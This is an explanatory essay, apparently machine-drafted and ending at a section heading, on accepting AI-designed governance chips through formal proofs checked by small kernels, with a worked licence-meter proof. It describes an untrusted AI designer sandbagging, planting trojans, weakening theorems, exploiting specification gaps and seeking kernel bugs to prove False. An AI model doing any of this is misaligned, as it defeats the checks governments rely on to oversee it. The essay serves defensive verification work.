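# Trusting an AI designer of governance hardware through small proof checkers

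## Why anyone would accept a governance chip designed by an untrusted AI

Governance hardware is circuitry that measures or limits how people use AI chips, so that a government, or several governments under a treaty, can enforce rules on AI. Its working part is a governance chip, which can be a separate chip or a block inside a larger one. It monitors AI accelerators (the processors that train and run large AI models) and reports on their use or restricts it under an agreed rule. So far, governance chips exist as proposals and early prototypes.

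AI systems have begun to design whole processors, and someone will eventually ask one to design a governance chip. The AI may be working against the people who would depend on the chip, because its training went wrong or because whoever controls it wants an advantage, and a modern chip is far too intricate for anyone to tell by inspecting it. One proposed solution, from mathematical logic, is to require the AI to provide a formal proof that the circuit obeys the rule, in steps so small that a short program can check each one. People can then audit the short program instead of following the proof themselves or trusting the AI.

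### What a governance chip does

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report commissioned by the British research agency ARIA, describes one well-developed proposal, flexHEG. FlexHEG has two parts. A guarantee processor sits between the accelerator and the rest of the world and can read the data and instructions that pass in either direction. A tamper-proof enclosure surrounds both chips. If someone tries to open it, a separate circuit wipes the secrets inside, including the key that the guarantee processor uses to sign its reports. The circuit can also blow microscopic fuses to disable the accelerator permanently.

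The signing key makes the reports useful. A guarantee processor could certify that a training run used fewer than a given number of FLOP (floating-point operations, the usual measure of computing work) without revealing the exact count, and processors in many enclosures could pool their records into one claim about a whole data centre. The chip could also enforce rules, for example by refusing large computations to an owner without a current licence, or by stopping the accelerator if the owner had not installed an update for three months. The owner alone or a quorum of states could have the power to set these rules.

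The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, has published a design that assumes less trust. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working paper by Cankaya, treats the state running a data centre and the state inspecting it as adversaries with the best hackers in the world. Taps on the network cables compute hashes of the traffic, which are short fingerprints that do not reveal the data. The taps send only the hashes to the inspecting state, and the operator keeps the data. The inspecting state later picks hashes at random, and the operator must feed the matching data into an isolated set of computers on the site, where each side has its own trusted machine. Both machines rerun the AI workload that the operator claims to have run, and a verdict leaves the isolated system only if they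 agree. Optical splitters and one-way links, simple enough for both sides to inspect, control which data reaches each machine.

This arrangement doesn't require both states to trust the same digital chip. Cankaya advises researchers to stop putting much effort into processors that two rivals could both trust, and quotes a nuclear arms control review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

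That advice counts against flexHEG, but it is less clear how much it counts against proofs. Cankaya's main example is an attack on the silicon, in which researchers altered a chip's chemical doping without adding a single gate. A proof about a design does not cover such physical changes. But the MIRI design also relies on proofs. Cankaya regards formally verified logic, on a very small machine, as the only kind that can withstand every software attack. Each state still has to trust its own small machine, and if an AI designed that machine, the state must decide alone whether to trust the design, a question two states would face together under flexHEG.

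### What each government has to rule out

David Dalrymple, who originated the flexHEG concept, says in his talk *flexHEG* (2025) that the hardware's owner and the governing authority need different assurances. The owner must be sure that the hardware will never help anyone secretly read or alter the owner's data, whatever firmware arrives later, and that it will never stop working except under a published policy. The governing authority must be sure that the chip will block forbidden computations even when a foreign government is secretly helping the owner. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) turns these demands into engineering requirements. The system may contain no backdoors for surveillance or control and no deliberate security flaws, and third parties must be able to verify that it operates as expected.

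A dispute in 2025 illustrates how hard the first of these is to establish. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned the American chip company Nvidia over the H20, an AI chip designed to comply with US export limits. According to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (Tang, 2025), the regulator cited unnamed American experts for the claim that Nvidia had mature technology to locate its chips and disable them remotely. It also pointed to lawmakers in Washington who wanted tracking functions in exported chips. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced that May, would have required "security mechanisms" against smuggling. Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor, but the regulator had also asked it to submit "relevant proof materials", according to China Daily's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). It is hard to say what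 those could have been, since documents, source files and test results can't rule out a function that the company has chosen to hide.

Nvidia went on to argue that nobody should build such controls at all. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* recalls the Clipper Chip of 1993, an American encryption chip with built-in government access in which researchers found fundamental flaws, and calls a hardware kill switch a single point of failure. A published design with a public rule avoids the part of this argument that concerns secrecy. The objection about a single point of failure is harder to answer, because a governance chip would sit beside every accelerator it covers and one flaw would affect all of them at once. That is a reason to want much better evidence of correctness than chips usually get.

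Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, expect the same suspicion among parties to a treaty, even when the design is open. They cite Dual_EC_DRBG, an American cryptographic standard in which some observers suspect the US National Security Agency planted a subtle weakness. They suggest that experts from rival states could design the chip together and justify each choice. Alternatively, each bloc could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever their outputs differed.

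The first remedy is much weaker when the designer is an AI. A capable model can supply a plausible reason for any choice, so relying on its reasons still means trusting it. The second remedy roughly doubles the hardware overhead, and both blocs would still have to trust the enclosure around the mechanism that compares the two outputs. Proof is another option, at least for the logic. Aarne and Petrie think the guarantee processor's logical design is much easier to check after the fact than physical defences are.

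### How much of a chip AI already designs

One reason to involve an AI is to save time. Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, yet they guessed that manufacturers would need one to four years just to add it to all leading accelerator designs, before the slow replacement of older chips began. AI can speed up the design work, though it can do little to speed up the replacement.

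In 2025 AI's contribution was still small and local. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google DeepMind, proposed removing some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the TPU, Google's own accelerator, and the TPU's engineers confirmed that the circuit still computed the right results. The proposal changed the circuit's register-transfer level (RTL) description, which specifies its registers and how they change at each clock tick, usually in the language Verilog. Design tools turn RTL into a netlist, the list of logic gates and wires, and then into a layout, the geometric drawing that a factory works from.

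A year later, AI agents were taking chips from written requirements to finished layout. In *Design Conductor*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) gave their agent a 219-word requirements document, and within 12 hours it had produced the layout of a complete processor, VerCore, without human help. VerCore is about as fast as a cheap laptop chip from 2011. It existed only in simulation, and its layout was based on an academic design kit instead of a real factory's (TechSpot, *An AI agent just designed a complete RISC-V CPU from scratch*).

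In August 2026 the startup Architect Labs announced Redwood, an AI accelerator that its AI system designed and verified in under two weeks from a specification by two human architects. Redwood runs real language models on an FPGA, a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure. *Redwood* (2026) credits the AI system with everything below the specification, including the test environments and the formal proofs, and for governance chips, who wrote this evidence matters most. The Chinese business site 华尔街见闻, in *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, adds that the tests exercised over 95% of the code and functions of every block, and that part of the verification ran on the company's proprietary formal engine. A buyer who trusts the company may accept this evidence, but a rival government would be relying on a circuit and proofs from the same AI, and on a checker it cannot inspect.

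Another project that summer came closer to what a suspicious buyer would need. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) describes how one person, working evenings and weekends with a fleet of AI agents, started from empty code repositories and within five weeks had a chip design on its way to a shared manufacturing run. During the work, a general-purpose proof checker accepted a machine proof of a 1990 theorem that underlies the design. Expert teams had taken years to build earlier systems with proofs at every layer.

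People have kept the high-level decisions when AI agents design processors. In *LLM Agent-Based Design of RISC-V CPUs with FPGA-in-the-Loop Evaluation* (2026), a human set goals, suggested directions and approved the work, while agents wrote and verified the RTL. For Frostbite, a processor architecture that a startup's agents devised in November 2026, humans picked 25 test programs and let the agents tune on ten of them, according to TechSpot's *AI agents design new CPU architecture that's over 4x more efficient* (2026). Downing's *AI agents design an entirely new CPU architecture from scratch, startup claims* (2026) reports 4.59 times the performance per watt of a simple conventional core in pre-silicon tests. Even a cooperative designer does best on whatever its employers measure, and the gain was lower, at 3.83 times, on the 15 programs that the agents had not tuned for.

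### Checking a proof without trusting its author

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) is the best-known statement of the idea of asking such a designer for a proof. Its argument starts from the fact that a formal proof can be extremely hard to find but is easy to check. Finding one can be hard because a proof is a string of symbols, and the number of candidate strings grows exponentially with length. By contrast, a checker for the proof language Metamath takes only about 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

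AI can help find proofs, which is harder than checking them. If a proof has length 2*n*, a blind search through binary strings faces about 2^(2*n*) candidates, but someone who guesses the halfway point can search for two proofs of length *n* and face only 2^*n* + 2^*n*. For *n* = 20, that is roughly two million instead of a trillion. Language models are good at making such guesses, and a wrong guess does no harm because the checker examines only the finished string. Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that people can validate a proof whether or not the AI that found it shares their aims. Under their plan, AI may write the code and the proof but not the checker, and people stay in charge of the specification, with AI assistance.

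The kernel is the program that accepts or rejects a finished proof. The specification is the formal statement of what the chip must do, including every definition and assumption it uses.

A toy case shows how the two work together. Suppose a governance chip counts the operations an accelerator performs and holds a signal at 1 for as long as the total is within a limit *L*. Let *a*(*i*) be the number of operations in clock tick *i*, and *c*(*t*) the signal at tick *t*. The specification could read:

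For every possible sequence of inputs and every tick *t*, if *c*(*t*) = 1 then *a*(1) + *a*(2) + … + *a*(*t*) ≤ *L*.

Suppose the designer keeps the total in a 64-bit register, which rolls over to zero after about 1.8 × 10^19. On an accelerator that performs 10^15 operations a second, with *L* at 10^19, the signal correctly drops to 0 after a little under three hours. After a little over five hours, the register rolls over and the signal returns to 1. A simulation of a few seconds of operation misses this fault, whether the designer introduced it by accident or on purpose. The proof requirement catches it, because the statement is false for this circuit and a false statement has no valid proof. The designer cannot proceed until it repairs the counter.

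Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no AI, however intelligent, can prove a falsehood. This is true of a sound logic, but it is true of a particular kernel only if the kernel has no bug that lets it accept an invalid proof, and several such bugs came to light in 2026. They also acknowledged that hardware lagged behind software, and listed a rigorous framework for provably compliant hardware among the unsolved problems.

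Omohundro later explicitly described the scheme for hardware. A possibly unsafe AI would generate hardware designs together with proofs that they meet stated goals, trusted systems would check the proofs with little computation, and people could then use the designs without having to trust the AI. Early critics agreed that nobody has to trust the AI if there is a specification that a checker can read, but they argued that writing the right specification is the hard part. One of them expected to need an AI to write it.

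The critics had a point, and the problem can arise even without malice. The VerCore team found that when the requirements did not mention cycles per instruction, their agent sometimes produced a processor that handled branches much more slowly but still met the requirements as written. A hostile designer would look for such omissions.

### What the designer can do, and what it may want

The untrusted designer writes the RTL and the proof, and may be better at both than any human reviewer. It knows the specification and the kernel's source code, since both must be public for rival states to accept them. It can therefore test any number of submissions in private and hand over only one that passes. It has more influence over the result if people let it draft part of the specification, or if an AI wrote some of the design tools.

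Accepting the chip means assuming that the AI cannot alter the proof checker's kernel or the computer on which people run it, change the specification after people have approved it, or touch the chip in the factory. Each of these assumptions needs its own defence.

The AI might have aims of its own, such as adding a secret input that lifts the limit on training runs. It might also have been trained to cheat for a company or government, for example by letting it forge certificates for its own data centres or switch off a rival's accelerators. In either case, the AI could add a trojan, which is circuitry deliberately included to do something the users have not agreed to. A trojan may lie dormant until a rare input sets it off.

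Cankaya relies largely on deterrence against human cheats. A state that must stay hidden will not cheat if the likelihood of detection times the harm from exposure exceeds what it hopes to gain. Nobody can apply that formula to an AI designer with any confidence, because nobody knows how much exposure would harm it or whether it would weigh that harm as a state does. Random inspections that would deter a government may not deter an AI, which makes checking the design itself more attractive.

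A designer may also hold back effort without planting anything. Language models can perform below their ability on a task, which is called sandbagging. Petrie and colleagues say that making tests of AI models robust when someone has trained a model to underperform on them is a very difficult open problem. Because a governance chip exists to restrain AI systems, an untrusted AI might have a motive to design it poorly and not disclose this.

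A proof requirement does little to stop a designer from holding back, because it can expose a wrong design but cannot compel a good one. In the toy case, a circuit that holds *c* at 0 forever satisfies the specification, since it never certifies anything falsely, but it is useless. People can rule out that circuit by also requiring the signal to be 1 whenever the total is within the limit, but they cannot rule out holding back in general. A designer can still deliver a chip that is correct but slow, or report after a month that it found no proof, and the kernel's check does not show whether it tried. Since the kernel applies the same check whoever wrote the proof, people can give the same specification to many AI systems from different makers and take the best submission that passes, which works unless they all hold back.

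### The links of the chain

Everything that must be right for the conclusion to hold, although no proof covers it, makes up the trusted base. The purpose of the whole arrangement is to take the designer out of the trusted base and leave behind only things that people can inspect. What they have to inspect becomes visible on the way from the proof to the working chip, in this order:

1. The theorem. Someone has to translate the RTL into a mathematical object, so that "this circuit obeys the rule" becomes a statement a proof can be about.
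2. The kernel, which has to reject every bad proof, including proofs that a capable adversary has built to exploit its bugs.
3. The specification. A true theorem about the wrong requirement protects nobody.
4. Circuitry that the specification does not mention, where a trojan can sit without making any proven statement false.
5. The design tools that turn the RTL into a netlist and a layout, after the proof is finished.
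6. The manufactured chip, which may differ from the layout that the factory received.

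## How a chip design becomes a theorem that a small program can check

A designer could cheat as early as the step that translates the RTL into a mathematical object, because a flawless proof may describe a different circuit from the one that is built. The acceptance procedure therefore has to specify who performs each step and in what order.

### The acceptance procedure

People finalise and publish the specification before the designer starts. It is a formula Spec(*C*), in which *C* stands for the circuit yet to be designed. They also publish the definitions it depends on, such as what each Verilog construct does and what makes a licence valid. The designer sends back two files, a circuit and a proof. The people who will rely on the chip use their own software to substitute the circuit for *C*, which gives them the exact theorem that the proof has to establish. The kernel checks the proof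 against this theorem and accepts or rejects it. If the kernel accepts the proof, the same circuit file goes on to the design tools. People hash the file when the kernel runs and again when the tools start, so that they can detect a swap.

The designer never writes the theorem, which matters even when the AI is cooperative. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that an AI agent wrote a 7,800-line correctness proof in four days, when a comparable proof had taken months by hand. The essay, by a compiler researcher who watched the agent work, also warns that models sometimes silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. If people have fixed the theorem in advance, the kernel rejects a proof of a weaker one because it doesn't match.

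Proof languages let an author skip a proof by declaring a new axiom or leaving a placeholder (in Lean, the word "sorry"). An acceptance procedure also has to reject any file that contains a placeholder, an added axiom or code marked unsafe. *CircuitProver* (Yang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a system in which an AI agent proves circuits correct in Lean, applies the same rule to the final file before counting a task as solved.

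Nobody has to read the proof itself. In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026), AI agents verify a small operating system, xv6, down to the RISC-V processor it runs on. The proof files contain 1.6 million lines in the language Rocq, but a reader can ignore most of them as long as Rocq validates them and they lead to the right final theorem. If an agent states an intermediate lemma in a way that doesn't fit the rest of the proof, the proof of the final theorem fails.

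### Circuits as states and steps

A digital circuit stores its state only in its registers. Between clock ticks, its gates compute new register values from the old ones and the inputs. Three things therefore describe the whole circuit: the set of possible states, the starting state, and a transition function, step(*s*, *i*), which gives the next state for a state *s* and an input *i*. A state is reachable if a finite sequence of inputs leads to it from the starting state. A claim about everything the chip will ever do is then a claim about every reachable state.

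Lyu, Dong and colleagues (2026) automated this translation in *Rtl2lean* for designs in SystemVerilog, the modern form of Verilog. Their program writes a Lean definition of the state, the starting state and the step function, and defines reachability by applying the step function repeatedly. Yang and colleagues do something similar for Chisel, a language engineers use to generate Verilog.

The translator is now part of the trusted base, since the kernel checks only its output. Neither team proved its translator correct. At small bit widths, Yang and colleagues ran the original circuit and the Lean version on every possible input and compared the results. This should catch most accidental errors, but it is weaker against a designer that knows the translator's source code and looks for a construct that the translator gets wrong only at full width.

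Translating in the other direction avoids this problem. In *Building Verified Hardware and Verified Stacks in HOL*, Lööw (2021) wrote circuits inside a theorem prover, HOL4, and built a generator that turns each one into Verilog together with a proof that the two behave alike. A user still has to trust the top-level specification, the formal account of what Verilog means, and the prover. The layers in between add nothing to that list, however complicated they are.

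One person and a fleet of AI agents combined these methods in a chip they designed in the summer of 2026. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* reports that the first submitted version had 902 flip-flops, which are one-bit registers. Software generated 288 of them from definitions and proofs that Lean's kernel had checked, while agents wrote the RTL for the other 614 in the ordinary way. Automated equivalence checks, outside the kernel, compared the Verilog with the Lean output and the netlist with the Verilog. The paper gives a practical reason for ending the kernel's role at the Lean output: as of August 2026, it found no public tool that could import Verilog in general into Lean.

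### A licence meter, proved in full

Suppose a governance chip provides computing time in fixed portions. It has a 10-bit counter, which can hold numbers up to 1,023, and a status byte that outsiders can read. Both start at zero. When a valid signed licence arrives, the chip sets the counter to 1,000 and keeps the accelerator off for that clock tick. On any other tick, if the counter is above zero, the chip enables the accelerator and subtracts one from the counter. If the counter is at zero, the accelerator stays off.

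The specification has two properties.

- **P:** the chip enables the accelerator only when the counter is above zero.
- **S:** the chip enables the accelerator for at most 1,000 ticks between one valid licence and the next.

P follows from the definition of the enabling signal, with no need to consider the chip's history. It is also weak. S is the limit people want, because a chip that never subtracted anything would satisfy P and run forever on a single licence.

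S is harder because it concerns the past, and no register records how many ticks the accelerator has run since the last licence. The proof adds a variable called *used*, which resets to zero when a licence arrives and goes up by one on every enabled tick. This variable exists only in the proof, and nothing in the chip reads it, so it cannot change what the chip does. S can now be stated as the claim that *used* is at most 1,000 in every reachable state.

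Induction is the natural method: show that the statement is true at the start, then that no single tick can make it false. Applied to S directly, it fails. Consider a state with *used* at 1,000 and the counter at 5. It satisfies S, but on the next tick *used* becomes 1,001. The real chip can never get into this state, yet nothing in the assumption "*used* is at most 1,000" rules it out. The remedy is to prove something stronger that does rule it out:

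*used* + *counter* ≤ 1,000.

An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and stays true after every clock tick. The proof that this statement is an invariant has one case for the start and three for a tick.

| Case | Accelerator | New counter | New *used* | New sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A valid licence arrives | off | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| No licence, counter above zero | on | counter − 1 | *used* + 1 | same as before |
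| No licence, counter at zero | off | 0 | *used* | same as before |

For the starting state, the kernel evaluates 0 + 0 and confirms that the result is at most 1,000. For the licence case, it does the same with 0 + 1,000.

In the third row, the proof rewrites (*used* + 1) + (*counter* − 1) as *used* + *counter*, which was at most 1,000 by assumption. This step is valid only if the counter is at least 1, because a 10-bit register at zero rolls over to 1,023 when the circuit subtracts one. The kernel therefore accepts the step only with evidence that the counter is above zero, which the condition of the case supplies. If the designer had left the test for zero out of the circuit, that condition would be missing and the proof could not be finished.

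In the last row nothing changes, so the assumption itself is the conclusion.

The kernel then confirms that the cases cover everything the transition function can do. A crude trojan would fail this check. If the designer had added a secret input that refills the counter without a licence, the transition function would have another branch, after which the sum could be as high as 2,000. The proof would need a row for that branch, and nobody could write one. Once all the rows are in place, the kernel matches them against the rule of induction, which yields the invariant for every reachable state. Since the counter is never negative, *used* alone is at most 1,000, which is S.

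Lean checks proofs by type checking. The theorem is a type, the proof is an expression, and the kernel checks whether the expression has that type.

The theorem takes the arrival of a valid licence as given. A complete specification would also have to define which bit patterns count as a valid signature and assume that nobody can forge one. Neither property involves the status byte, so the proof holds whatever the chip writes there.

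With 18 bits of memory, the meter has only 262,144 states, few enough for a computer to try them all. A chip with 902 flip-flops has 2^902 states, or about 10^271, which is too many to try. The inductive proof needs the same four rows whether a licence allows a thousand ticks or a billion billion, provided the register is wide enough.

### Why checking is easier than finding

The meter's circuit doesn't suggest adding *used* to the counter, so someone has to think of it, usually after a failed attempt has turned up a troublesome state such as the one with *used* at 1,000 and the counter at 5. In a real processor, an invariant may have to relate many registers at once, and the search can go through many wrong guesses. The designer does this search and discards the wrong guesses. The kernel receives only the invariant that worked and goes through the rows. Lean took 5.6 seconds to check all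 403 theorems that Lyu and colleagues' program generated for six small designs, or about 14 milliseconds per theorem.

For a circuit of fixed size, software can often fill in the rows without human or AI insight. For each row, a program called a SAT solver checks whether any choice of zeros and ones makes the invariant hold before the tick and fail after it. If such a choice exists, the solver prints the bits and anyone can try them. If none exists, which is what a designer hopes for, the solver has no bits to print and has to give some other evidence.

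The usual evidence is a certificate in a format called LRAT, which *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (2016) introduced. The solver works on clauses, which are lists of alternatives of which at least one must hold. Take four clauses about two bits, *a* and *b*:

1. *a* or *b*
2. *a* or not *b*
3. not *a* or *b*
4. not *a* or not *b*

No choice of bits satisfies all four clauses, and an LRAT certificate shows this in two lines. Line 5 adds the clause "*a*" and cites 1 and 2, because if *a* were 0, clause 1 would force *b* to be 1, and clause 2 would fail. Line 6 adds a contradiction and cites 5, 3 and 4, because *a* is 1 by line 5, so *b* is 1 by clause 3, and clause 4 fails. The citations make the checker simple. The older DRAT format omits them, so its checkers have to search for the right clauses, which commonly takes about twice as long as solving the problem did.

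With the citations, checking keeps up with solving. In *Faster LRAT Checking Than Solving with CaDiCaL* (2023), Pollitt, Fleury and Biere had a leading solver write the citations as it works, which substantially cut the total time to produce and check a proof. Lammich then wrote a checker that reads the certificate while the solver is still running, and proved the checker correct. It adds very little computation and is as fast as the best unverified checker. *Happy Ending* (2024) proves that any 30 points in the plane with no three in a line include the corners of an empty hexagon. The solver for that proof sent its certificate straight into a verified checker, so nobody had to store the file.

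Storage is a concern because a certificate can have a huge number of lines, even if each one is easy to check. *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems* (2026) puts the largest certificates at hundreds of terabytes. The tool it describes turns a certificate into a Lean theorem that can be used in a larger proof about a chip. On a 276-megabyte certificate, this takes about 15 times as much processor time as Lammich's checker. The advantage is that the theorem refers to exactly the formula that the solver refuted, so no one has to trust a separate program to confirm that the formulas match.

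*Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) also shows a tradeoff between speed and trust. It describes an LRAT checker that AI agents wrote along with a proof that it is correct. On 65 certificates of up to 4.6 gigabytes, the checker was as fast as the best unverified one. It was about eight times as fast as cake_lpr, an older verified checker, on the smaller certificates that both handled. But cake_lpr's guarantee covers the machine code that the computer executes, whereas the new checker's guarantee relies on the ordinary Rust compiler. The slower checker looks like the better choice for a governance chip, since a state might spend months negotiating over the chip anyway.

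### Certificates for whole circuits

An LRAT proof certifies the answer to one question about bits. For a complete circuit, the corresponding evidence is a witness circuit, a second circuit that is often a modified copy of the first. The witness circuit has its own property, which is strong enough to prove by induction. For the licence meter, it could be a copy with an added *used* counter and the property *used* + *counter* ≤ 1,000.

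*Introducing Certificates to the Hardware Model Checking Competition* (Froleyks, Yu and colleagues, 2025) defines five checks. Every starting state of the chip must match a starting state of the witness, and every transition of the chip must match a transition of the witness. The witness's property must imply the chip's. It must also hold at the start and survive each step, as in the table above. A SAT solver can perform each check.

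The witness may leave out registers that don't matter to the property, such as the meter's status byte. One program in the competition regularly produced witnesses much smaller than the circuits they certified. Small witnesses are easier to check, and they show that large parts of a chip may play no role in the proof of its safety.

The competition, in which research teams race programs called model checkers on the same circuits, made certificates mandatory in 2024. The certificates were on average 1.74 times the size of the original circuit. Checking every certificate added 34% to the winning program's time, but it still beat the previous champion, which produces no certificates. *Hardware Model Checking Competition 2025* (Preiner, Froleyks and Biere, 2025) reports 33 hours of checking compared with 900 hours of solving at the level of individual bits, though the 900 hours include failed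 attempts.

In the 2024 competition, 44 of the 1,536 certificates were wrong, and 21 of those were supposed proofs that a circuit was safe. When the organisers tested the entries on randomly generated circuits before the competition, every program produced invalid certificates. These teams were honest and had good reason to be careful. A bare "verified" from a tool that the designer ran is therefore very weak evidence, even when no one suspects the designer.

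Unlike an LRAT checker, the checker for witness circuits depends on a large program, because it hands the five questions to a SAT solver. Those questions can also be hard to solve. Froleyks, Yu and Biere (2025) list a circuit that the winning program had proved safe in 823 seconds, but for which MiniSat, an older solver, had not finished two of the five checks after ten hours. A stronger solver finished checking every valid certificate within the time limit. The two formats can be combined so that the designer supplies the witness, the solver supplies an LRAT certificate for each of the five answers, and a small verified checker checks those certificates. People would then have to trust only that checker and the program that writes out the five questions, not the solver.

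### What earlier schemes assumed about the supplier

Mechanical proofs about hardware go back to the early 1980s. Mike Gordon at the University of Cambridge released a system called LCF_LSM in 1983 and used it to prove that a small computer correctly carries out its instruction set. Its successor, HOL, is the ancestor of the prover that Lööw used. In these systems only a short core program can create a theorem, so a faulty proof script can fail but cannot produce a false result. A colleague supplied the design that Gordon verified. Both wanted it to be correct, and the proof was meant to find their mistakes. Chip companies took up formal methods in the 1990s for the same reason, after a faulty division circuit in Intel's Pentium processor showed how much a mistake in silicon can cost.

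In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), George Necula dropped the assumption of good faith and considered a computer that has to run a program from an unknown source. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for instance that the program must stay within its own memory. The supplier sends the program with a proof that it obeys the policy. The owner's machine works out from the program itself what the proof must show, then checks that the proof shows it. If the check passes, the program that arrived is safe under the policy, even if the supplier is malicious or someone altered the files on the way. The owner has to trust only the policy and the checking software.

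Drzevitzky, Kastens and Platzner applied the idea to circuits in *Proof-Carrying Hardware* (2009). In their scheme, a buyer loads circuit modules from an untrusted supplier into a running FPGA. The buyer knows what function each module should compute, and the supplier attaches a SAT solver's proof that the module computes it. Their first version handled circuits without memory, whose proofs don't need induction.

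*Proof-Carrying Hardware Intellectual Property* (Love, Jin and Makris, 2012) describes the case closest to the governance chip. A company buys a circuit block as source code and fears that the vendor has hidden a trojan in it. The buyer and vendor agree on a list of security properties. The vendor writes proofs in Coq (now called Rocq) that the code has these properties, and the buyer checks the proofs against the code it received. The buyer still has to trust the list of properties, the formal description of Verilog and the tools that process the code afterwards.

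The scheme also applies to an untrusted AI designer, but an AI differs from a commercial vendor in two ways. In 2012, a vendor had to pay experts to write every proof by hand, so buyers could ask for only a few. They can ask for far more from an AI, which can produce proofs in large numbers. An AI can also search for faults in Coq with little effort, whereas a vendor was unlikely to spend years doing so to sell one circuit block.

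### How well AI writes hardware proofs

The scheme is useful only if the designer can produce the proofs, which it can for small circuits. Yang and colleagues assembled 63 tasks, including adders, memories and control logic, and ran the same procedure with four of Anthropic's models. Haiku 4.5 proved 31 of the 63, Sonnet 4.6 proved 47, Sonnet 5 proved 60, and Opus 4.8 proved all of them, in about eight minutes each on average. Without the team's library of reusable lemmas and advice, Opus 4.8 still proved 58. An older tool that relies on automated solvers proved 31, mostly because its front end failed on many designs.

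One of their proofs, similar to the licence meter example, is about a carry-skip adder, which splits two long numbers into blocks and adds them block by block, with a shortcut for blocks that only pass a carry along. The agent proved that a single block is correct with and without the shortcut, and then that correct blocks together produce a correct sum, for any number of blocks of any width. A model checker would have had to check each width separately.

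These circuits are small, averaging 43 lines of Chisel. The team also tried the multipliers and dividers from two open-source processors, the longest at 377 lines, and the agent proved all four correct in 4 to 50 minutes. A governance chip would need a proof about a whole system, including signature checks and communication, and results on separate blocks are weak evidence of how much work it would take to join them.

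CircuitProver also departs from the acceptance procedure because its agent translates the English specification into the formal one, a job that people must not give to an untrusted designer. The figures measure how often a cooperative AI can finish a proof, and they apply to a hostile setting only if people write the formal statements.

Lyu and colleagues report a 100% success rate for their 403 theorems, but this has little to do with AI because fixed templates produced the theorems and proofs without calling a language model. Most are simple facts such as "this register keeps its value when that input is 0". Only 45 are properties that an engineer would recognise as requirements.

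Results from software give some idea of how models perform on larger collections of tasks. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 423 specifications in Lean. For each one, the model had to write a program and prove it correct. It solved 95.0% of the tasks with up to 50 model calls per task.

The one-person chip project logged its errors. In the first two weeks, its checks caught more than 250, including overbroad claims and theorems that did not match their author's intent. No incorrect proof got into the record. When AI writes the proofs and a kernel checks them, the remaining mistakes are mostly in the statements.

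### Who runs the check

A proof's validity doesn't depend on who checks it. Two rival governments that have agreed on a specification can each download the circuit and the proof, then run a kernel that their own experts wrote or audited on a computer in their own building. Neither has to trust the other's result, or an international inspectorate's. If one kernel accepts the proof and the other rejects it, at least one kernel has a fault, and the governments hold back the chip until the fault is found. The check takes little enough computing that universities and newspapers could repeat it too.

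The kernel runs on a processor, whose design must also be trusted. Lööw's thesis offers a partial solution. It describes a verified processor called Silver, which runs on an FPGA, and a proof checker whose correctness theorem extends from the program down to Silver's circuitry. Silver is a slow proof of concept, but it would let a government check a proof without relying on a commercial processor's design.

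All this assumes that both governments are allowed to see the circuit. A company that builds the governance chip into its own accelerator may refuse to publish the design, since it could reveal how the rest of the product works. The governments could still check the formal proof through a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces others that someone holds data with a certain property without revealing the data. Here the data would be the formal proof, and the property would be that a kernel would accept it.

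Laufer, Ozdemir and Boneh built such a system for Lean in *zkPi* (2024). It turns the work of Lean's kernel into a large set of equations and produces a short cryptographic proof that someone has a solution to them. With a limit of 4.5 minutes per theorem, it succeeded on 57.9% of the theorems in Lean's standard library but only 14.1% of those in mathlib, the main library of advanced mathematics. An ordinary kernel checks most such theorems in a fraction of a second. At that speed, producing a cryptographic proof for a complete chip with zkPi was far from practical in 2024.

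Solver certificates may suit hardware better because each line is so simple. In *Proving UNSAT in Zero Knowledge* (2022), Luo and colleagues showed how to check a SAT solver's proof while revealing only the proof's dimensions, and they tested the method on problems from verifying Linux drivers. In *zkSMT* (2024), Luick and colleagues extended the approach to solvers that also handle arithmetic.

The circuit must be hidden along with the proof, because it is part of the theorem's statement. The public statement would then be roughly "there is a circuit with this hash, and it satisfies Spec". Without the hash, it would establish only that some acceptable circuit exists, which was never in doubt. The factory's customers would also need evidence that the chip was made from the file with that hash. Hiding the circuit adds cryptographic assumptions to the trusted base, and an AI that found a weakness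 in them could forge a certificate for a chip that breaks the rule. The other government also could not inspect the circuit for problems the specification doesn't cover, such as odd behaviour in the status byte.

Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, propose a less demanding compromise for AI decisions in general. Before acting on an AI's output, whoever relies on it has an independent program check the accompanying proof, then enters a cryptographic commitment to the specification, output, proof and checker version in a permanent public ledger. The commitment reveals none of these, but nobody can change them afterwards, and an auditor can later demand to see them. For a governance chip, the company would commit to the design and proof on the day the chip ships, and inspectors from the other state would open both only in a dispute. Until then, that state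 would be relying on someone else's check.

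## Can the proof checker withstand a hostile prover?

In the logics of provers such as Lean and Rocq, a contradiction implies every statement. If a designer gets the kernel to accept a proof of False, which has no valid proof, it can "prove" in one more step that its circuit obeys the rule. The licence meter with a secret refill input would then pass. The designer can look anywhere in the kernel for a bug that lets it prove False, including in parts that have nothing to do with circuits.

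### Two ways to keep the kernel small

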